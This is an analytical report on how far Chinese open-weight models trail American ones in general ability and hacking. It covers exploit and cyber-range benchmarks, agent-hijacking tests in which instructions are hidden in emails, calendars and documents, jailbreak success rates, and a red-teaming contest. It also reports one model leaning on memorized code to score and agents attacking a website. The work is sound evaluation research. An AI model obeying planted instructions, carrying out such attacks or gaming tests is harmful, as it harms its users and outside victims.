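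Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so comparing open with closed models is almost the same as comparing China with the United States. The seven-month average is longer partly because it goes back to 2023. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 was released.

Estimates of the lag are longer when they rely on private tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a public test of command-line work, and the company vals.ai runs every model on it with the same agent program. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7, which was two months older, and about four points behind Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private PortBench, it was 19 points behind Opus 4.8. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The figure also leaves out models that American companies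 have built but not released.

Public leaderboards make the gap look smallest. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, suggests that Chinese models caught up rapidly, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Some of these leaderboards rank models by votes, in which people choose the better of two answers. When both answers to an everyday question are good, the vote depends on style and presentation. A model that wins 55% of the votes is only about 35 points ahead on an Elo scale, but it could be far ahead on tasks that voters rarely try, such as a long programming job.

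Kimi K3's standing against American models depends heavily on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published by scaling01 a day after the model's release in July, reported that it was beating all other models on WebDev Arena, where models have to build attractive web pages. Kimi K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of its developer's 35 published benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly worse than the best American models at hacking. CAISI has no estimate of the overall lag for Kimi K3, the model that did most to persuade people that China had caught up.

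### Widening, steady or narrowing

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months with V4 Pro to six with GLM-5.2 about two months later, an apparent sign of fast Chinese progress. This implies that the two models matched American models released about four months apart, though GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro outside hacking. The drop in the estimate therefore probably came largely from hacking or from changes in the method.

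The July evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2 and therefore no longer covered abstract reasoning. The report doesn't say how CAISI weighted the remaining four fields. If it weighted them equally, the share for hacking, GLM-5.2's strongest area relative to V4 Pro, rose from a fifth of the total to a quarter.

The models being compared also changed. The May chart showed each country's most capable "publicly released" models. The July chart omits that phrase, and its results include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general release and beat GPT-5.5 on PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified. Including Mythos Preview can make the American line steeper and the capability gap at a given date larger. The six-month figure would be the same without it, because it doesn't change which older model GLM-5.2 matches.

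The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted the May chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. It also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. But CAISI did not mention widening in its own text, and wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

*US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a blog post that reads approximate scores off the same chart, found that American and Chinese scores rose at similar rates, with Chinese models six to nine months behind. By its figures, Chinese models rose from about 150 points in January 2025 to 800 in April 2026, or 43 points a month. American models rose from about 100, starting with GPT-4o, to 1250. The post dates GPT-4o to January 2024, which gives about 42 points a month, but the model came out in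 May 2024, which gives about 49. With the correct date, the lag would grow by about a month and a half each year, though errors in reading the chart could account for much of that.

In the summer, many commentators thought the gap was closing fast. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months. Weeks later, he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to The Next Web (2026). CAISI's results don't support that, because they put GLM-5.2 level with a model from the previous December. After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer models that could regain some of the lead.

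Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on the same index. By late November, after the tests changed, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind.

Overall, the lag seems to have moved up and down with each release, without a clear trend between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag grew only from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months. The autumn evidence points to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap will grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad and to train on the outputs of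 American models. The article also presents Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months as general, but that figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking.

### Is there one kind of ability?

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability, so a model with a higher score should have a better chance on every task. In the May results, Opus 4.6 was 199 points above V4 Pro overall, but V4 Pro beat it on four of the nine tests. Its margins were one to five points, so each win could be chance. However, all four wins were in science and mathematics, which suggests that V4 Pro is relatively better at exam questions than at long practical tasks.

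CAISI partly accepts this, as shown by its separate IRT model for hacking. On hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a more recent American model than it did overall. The overall lag is an average across abilities, and the lag is close to zero in mathematics but longer in software engineering, so someone worried about a particular danger needs the lag for the relevant ability.

The formula also treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, and it doesn't account for guessing. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA-Diamond, a model that guesses at random will still get some answers right. This has little effect on the strongest models, which score around 90%, but it could make older and weaker models look better than they are, which would flatten the early part of a trend line.

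### Are 35 models enough?

Psychologists developed IRT for exams with many students and a modest number of questions, but AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing four methods of fitting IRT models on simulated results, covering 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Some traditional methods were too slow to use on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes produced unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

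CAISI's 35 models are a small set, and their abilities are probably clustered because a few companies built many of them. The simple formula should help, since it has only one number to estimate per task, but CAISI hasn't said which fitting method it used. CAISI's broad conclusions still look robust. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied on the other, so no reasonable method would reverse them. The size of the gap is less certain, and the estimate in months depends on it.

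A plain average, the alternative to a statistical model, has hidden assumptions of its own. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication, argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results, partly because they quantify uncertainty better and estimate how hard each task is. IRT can also reduce the number of questions a test needs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that researchers have used it to cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their original 28,632 questions. CAISI likewise used IRT to estimate V4 Pro's score on a hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

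The method is at its weakest in the Kimi K3 assessment. UK AISI and CAISI estimated the model's hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate's interval was wider than those for the other models. They acknowledged this in the report.

### Are the trend lines straight?

There is good evidence for fitting a straight line to American models' scores. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This supports CAISI's decision to start its lines at o1, since a single line through the periods before and after o1 would fit neither.

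The Chinese line is less well supported. The blog post lists only eight Chinese frontier models in the May chart, and V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than the previous one, Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Today. That gain took about three months, a faster pace than the American frontier's. If the line had ended with Kimi K2.5, it would have shown China much further behind.

The shaded bands in CAISI's July charts show the range of straight lines consistent with the data at the 95% level. They don't show whether progress follows a straight line. Its pace has already changed once, when reasoning models arrived, and could change again.

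The age of the tests can also distort a trend line. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all models over time with one fixed set of benchmarks, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". Once the leading models approach full marks, the followers seem to catch up even if the real gap is unchanged. CAISI reduces this problem by using IRT to link older benchmarks to newer and harder ones, but the leading models are already close to full marks on its mathematics tests.

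Projecting such trends is even riskier. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months puts closed models 0.8 doublings ahead, and open models gain about 0.075 doublings a month, so they would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The estimate also depends on a fit to METR's data up to the start of September, just before the gap on the Artificial Analysis index began to widen.

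## Tests of hacking ability

By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were about as good at hacking as American models that were four to seven months older. The gap was smallest on short, self-contained tasks and larger when a model had to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

### Puzzles, exploits and a simulated network

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, which come from hacking competitions and courses. The solver receives a deliberately flawed program or system and must recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which proves that the attack worked. CAISI used the Cybench set of puzzles in 2025. In 2026 it switched to CTF-Archive, which it built from 285 difficult puzzles on Arizona State University's cybersecurity platform.

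The scores are fairly precise because there are many puzzles, each with a clear right answer. A high score shows that a model has particular skills, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program, but not that it could combine them to attack a real target, because each puzzle is small and designed to be solvable.

Exploit-building tasks are closer to real attacks because they use flaws in real software. CAISI used CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in 2025 and ExploitBench in 2026. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities per flaw, 656 in total, and CAISI reports the percentage the model achieved.

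A model that gets through the early stages on every flaw but never takes control of the target could therefore score 30%, so the score isn't the share of flaws that a model can fully exploit. The model can also see from the patch roughly where the flaw is, so ExploitBench doesn't test whether it could find an unknown flaw by itself.

The third test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks. UK AISI and CAISI used one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, ending with the theft of data. The institutes estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

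Small differences in reliability have a large effect over 32 steps. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure. It would finish the chain in 19% of its attempts (0.95³²) and complete about 15 steps on average. With a 99% chance per step, it would finish 72% of its attempts and average about 27 steps. The real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, and a model can often retry. TechInformed notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done less than half the work.

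### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in CAISI's 2025 tests.

| Model | CVE-Bench (exploits) | Cybench (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

CAISI singled out hacking as an area where Kimi K2 Thinking improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1. That matches the puzzle results, where the two models tied, but understates Kimi's gain on exploits. Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, enough to overtake the American open-weight model gpt-oss, though it remained about 15 points behind GPT-5 and Opus 4.

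By 2026 CAISI had switched to harder tests. The next table comes from its July report, and the ± values are one standard error.

| Model | CTF-Archive (puzzles) | ExploitBench (exploits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 (estimated) | – |

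The estimate in the table is CAISI's only hacking score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but UK AISI has also tested the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported that V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks. But on "The Last Ones" it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest American models at hacking even then.

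CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it in June. It was about level with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's separate hacking scale. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so GLM-5.2 lagged by a little over four months in hacking, compared with six months in general ability.

The match with Opus 4.6 is approximate. In CAISI's May tests, Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the CTF-Archive puzzles, about seven points more than GLM-5.2 solved in July. If both scores are equally uncertain, that gap is around 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance, or GLM-5.2 could be slightly weaker. UK AISI also found the two models comparable on its own short tasks, which is good evidence that the match doesn't depend on CAISI's choice of tests.

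The table also shows why a single hacking score can mislead. GPT-5.5 solved 22 percentage points more puzzles than Opus 4.8, but their scores for building exploits were less than three points apart. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on exploits but slightly behind it on puzzles.

### Kimi K3

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI averaged the results of the American models with the strongest hacking ability. The Decoder reported the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

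| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The most serious result ExploitBench measures is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved about 5 of the 16 capabilities per flaw on average, while the leading American models achieved about 12. Kimi K3 thus often made some progress on a flaw but never produced a complete attack.

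Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, where it finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. It can therefore complete the simulation, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often, since its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the simulation before, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

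In earlier tests on the same range, Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of a UK AISI post. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 then became the second, finishing in two attempts. Kimi K3 was therefore about level with Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model that could also finish the range, and Moonshot released it on 16 July, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In that time, the American average rose from 22 steps for the best model to 28.5 for the leading group.

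Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar mix of progress and limits. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, which had not solved any challenge in one of the company's test suites. But Kimi K3 had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges.

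Kimi K3 was surprisingly weak at hacking for a model that did so well on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests the cause may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Moonshot could have got the same pattern of scores by putting less effort into hacking ability.

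### Two scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the Kimi K3 assessment published less than a week later gives it 24%. Neither report explains the difference, which amounts to about 20 of the 656 capabilities, or one extra capability for every two flaws.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the three-point difference, which is about 2.4 times its own standard error if both scores have a standard error of 0.9 points. A change in the setup is more likely. For the July report, CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, UK AISI's testing toolkit, limited each task to 300 messages, and turned on a feature called AutoNudge. The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't list any of these settings, so the institutes may have run GLM-5.2 again with different ones.

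According to KrASIA, Z.ai also reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which is exactly its score in the Kimi K3 assessment. Both figures may come from the same source, such as a run of the official version of ExploitBench, or the match may be a coincidence. If the institutes used an outside score for GLM-5.2 and their own for Kimi K3, part of the difference between the two models could come from the test setup. However, the institutes describe both scores as results of evaluations they ran themselves, so it seems more likely that they reran GLM-5.2.

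The mismatch doesn't change the ranking, because Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight or eleven points, depending on the figure used. But combining the two publications is risky. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% with the 38% that Opus 4.8 scored in July would probably underestimate the gap. If Kimi K3's score fell in the same proportion as GLM-5.2's under the July settings, it would be about 28%.

The American figures differ much more. The best score in the July report was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% in the Kimi K3 assessment. Newer models probably account for most of the difference, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, but a different setup may have contributed.

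### What the tests leave out

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The test range "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. Its designers also made sure that there was a path to the end, which a real network may not have. The range therefore measures whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack when nobody interferes.

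Kimi K3's place on the hacking scale is also uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench, whereas the other models' estimates include other kinds of hacking. The estimate of its general hacking ability could be too low or too high, depending on whether the model is better or worse at puzzles than at exploits. The average step Kimi K3 reached on the simulated network didn't count towards the estimate.

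The institutes ran the American models without their system-level safeguards, a version the public can't get. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. For an attacker without special access, the practical difference is therefore smaller than the gap between 32% and 76%, and an open-weight Chinese model may sometimes be more useful.

Models from both countries may also have memorized public software flaws during training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular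 had seen the same behaviour in closed models, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it. ExploitBench may be less exposed to this problem because it supplies the patch, but a model could still have memorized how someone else exploited the flaw.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four weeks after Kimi K3 came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to KrASIA, Z.ai put GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score at 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

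Japan's AI Safety Institute independently found a similar jump. In an evaluation it published on 30 October, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference is well within chance. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

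Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people regard open-weight rivals as dangerous, so its choice of tests deserves some caution. But Anthropic reported that a Chinese company had nearly matched one of its own most restricted models, a result that a company would not normally exaggerate. The Japanese evaluation also supports the general conclusion.

GLM-5.3 remained well behind the newest American models. Its success rate in Anthropic's test was 12%, equivalent to five of the 41 flaws. The leading American models scored 20 in the Kimi K3 assessment, although the two setups may differ. GLM-5.3 finished three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in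 a separate Irregular assessment, whose tests were not identical.

The same newspaper reported that NIST had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking tasks and had estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. This is the main sign that CAISI continued to assess Chinese models after Kimi K3. CAISI does not appear to have published GLM-5.3's scores, so it is unclear which tests the estimate is based on.

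The American lead disappears on easier tests of finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in A Security's November test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in the test applications, while GLM 5.3 and the best of the five American models each found 86%. The models worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, which may have done some of the planning that a model must do itself on a cyber range.

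### The lag in months

In a July post, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Both open-weight models it tested for the post, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese.

Like CAISI, the institute looked for older closed models with similar results. It used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The institute then ran "The Last Ones" and compared how far the models got.

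| Source | Chinese model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, cyber range | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
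| NIST, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Leading American systems | about 4 months |
| Barry at Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

The headline estimate of four to seven months excludes DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the cyber range, which was worse. UK AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. However, the institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune the tests to get the best out of them.

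The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays short. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. A four-month lag could therefore still mean a large gap in skill, and UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3 appears to have made much of it within about four and a half months, at least for building exploits. Epoch AI's estimate of a longer lag suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up as much in other kinds of hacking.

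### Once the weights are public

The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. When an American company builds a model with new hacking abilities, it can limit access to trusted partners, who use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before an open-weight model reaches the same level. After that, anyone can have the ability without the safeguards, and UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A developer can withdraw a hosted model or ban a customer, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

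If the lag shrinks from eight months to four, defenders have half as long to find flaws, and in that time software companies also have to write fixes and their customers have to install them. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted its use. The weights of GLM-5.3, which did about as well on ExploitBench, were due to be public by the end of August, less than five months later.

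Open-weight models can also make attacks cheaper to attempt. UK AISI estimated that one run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps little if the model always stalls early. Repeated runs help more with a model like Kimi K3, which sometimes finishes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network, repeated failures would give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

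Anyone can download these models' weights, but a model as large as Kimi K3 is too big to run on a personal computer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each. Most attackers would have to rent or steal computing power, which costs money and can leave traces. Smaller models are easier to run. Kumari reported that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned two known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 in fees.

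Defenders can use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder. UK AISI also notes that ordinary users can run an open-weight model privately, without depending on a provider that might change or withdraw it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to put basic security in place and to use AI in their own defence.

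## Tests of resistance to hijacking and misuse

A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if outsiders can take control of it, or if it will attack a target for anyone who asks. CAISI tests for both problems. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and to jailbreak than American ones. In 2026 GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than other Chinese models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build an exploit.

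### Who attacks whom

In agent hijacking, a third party uses an AI agent to harm its user. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and other content, such as an incoming email, as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts are instructions.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and the victims are people outside the conversation.

The two attacks call for different defences because the person running the model has different motives in each. A company that fears hijacking can put filters around its agent, restrict what the agent may do, or have an employee approve every payment. But someone who wants to misuse a model will remove any defence they can.

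### DeepSeek's models in 2025

For the hijacking tests in its first evaluation, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions for them to find. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login details.

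NIST's announcement gives only the ratio of 12, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Press reports on the full evaluation include the rates for some tasks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that agents running on DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, a ratio of about nine. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated for that task. The percentage-point gaps, 33 and 48, show the difference better than the ratio does.

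Even a 4% success rate for attackers is worrying for a company that lets an agent read its email. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker who sent 25 emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At 37%, five emails would give the attacker a 90% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a message once may keep resisting it, but an attacker can vary the message.

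The gap was even wider in the jailbreak tests. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American reference models to 8%. Ticong gives 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, on requests that included phishing and malware. CAISI's 94% falls just below Ticong's range, so the two sets of figures probably cover different models or requests.

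The most detailed criticism of these tests came from Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models and so has a stake in the argument. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak but attributed this to the company spending less money on safety training. He also objected that CAISI had not tested other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral, or older American ones. He argued that testing them would have made the problem look like one of open models in general.

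Hartford has a point about the range of comparisons. Only one of CAISI's four American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, which is too few to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. His remark that gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" would support his case, but he gave no figures. His request for older models is less convincing, because a company choosing a model in 2025 had little reason to care how GPT-3 would have done in 2020.

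### Hijacking tests in 2026

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives more detail on HijackEval, its private hijacking test. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides attacks in this material and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task fully, partly or not at all.

CAISI's main test used 31 publicly available attacks. It covered 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three places to hide the attack (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each combination, CAISI tried the attacks on practice scenarios, picked the one that worked best against that model, and measured its success rate on separate scenarios. Choosing the best attack imitates a real attacker, who would switch if one failed. Using separate scenarios avoids inflating the score, because the attack that does best on the practice scenarios has usually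 been a little lucky there.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is a good result for a model without added filters, but it is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because developers can train their models to resist public attacks. Before it took its present mandate, CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model that was among the best at resisting known attacks. New attacks tailored to that model succeeded much more often than the known ones.

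CAISI also ran an automated search for new attacks. A program proposes attacks and tries them on the model one at a time, while CAISI tracks the success rate of the best one found so far. CAISI repeated the search five times for each model and reported the median. The search measures how much effort an attacker needs, as well as whether a successful attack exists. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the American closed-weight ones.

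The search covered only one attacker task and one hiding place, so CAISI had reason to hedge when it wrote that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese models. The result also doesn't account for an advantage that open weights give attackers. They can run a search like this on their own copy of the model for as long as they like, without a provider noticing, and then use the best attack on a company that runs the same model.

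### A competition to hijack agents

American models are vulnerable to hijacking too. In March 2026, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported the results of a public contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The agents ran on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

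The 13 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta, and from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the contest, explains that the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, because people might otherwise have concentrated on a famous model or the first one listed. For most models the organisers also switched off "thinking", the long reasoning a model can do before it answers, so the results may not hold for agents that use it.

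"At least one successful attack" is an easy threshold for attackers to reach when the contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. Even a model that fell to only one attempt in 5,000 would almost certainly have failed. More usefully for a buyer, CAISI reported that the models differed sharply in how many attacks worked and that the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. A buyer therefore can't rely on a high benchmark score in place of a security test.

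After the contest, the researchers also tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, which suggests that models share some weakness in how they follow instructions. An attacker who beats a well-defended American model may therefore need little extra work to beat less robust models.

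The contest has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and names the US centre and UK AISI as partners in building the contest. The scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, deleted files and unintended payments. Because people keep inventing new attacks, repeated contests are less likely to become outdated than a fixed list of 31 attacks.

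### Which harmful requests models refuse

CAISI's misuse tests on GLM-5.2 covered hacking and biology. For hacking, it wrote 30 single-message requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The subjects included planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and getting past common defences. CAISI sent each request without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

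GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. CAISI also used keywords specific to each question to measure how much relevant detail the answers contained, and found that the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless, so counting agreement alone would make jailbreaks look more dangerous than they are.

The results were very different when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 exploit work without a stated malicious purpose. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed, up to 300, before the model or its provider's filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards react to malicious wording and don't fully prevent help with attacks when that wording is missing.

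Whether this is a failure depends on who makes the request. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and their requests can look identical to a criminal's. The News International's *Chinese AI model’s role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026) describes a worry that rigid American safeguards could hold back legitimate defenders and push them towards GLM-5.2. CAISI's tests can't settle this because they don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

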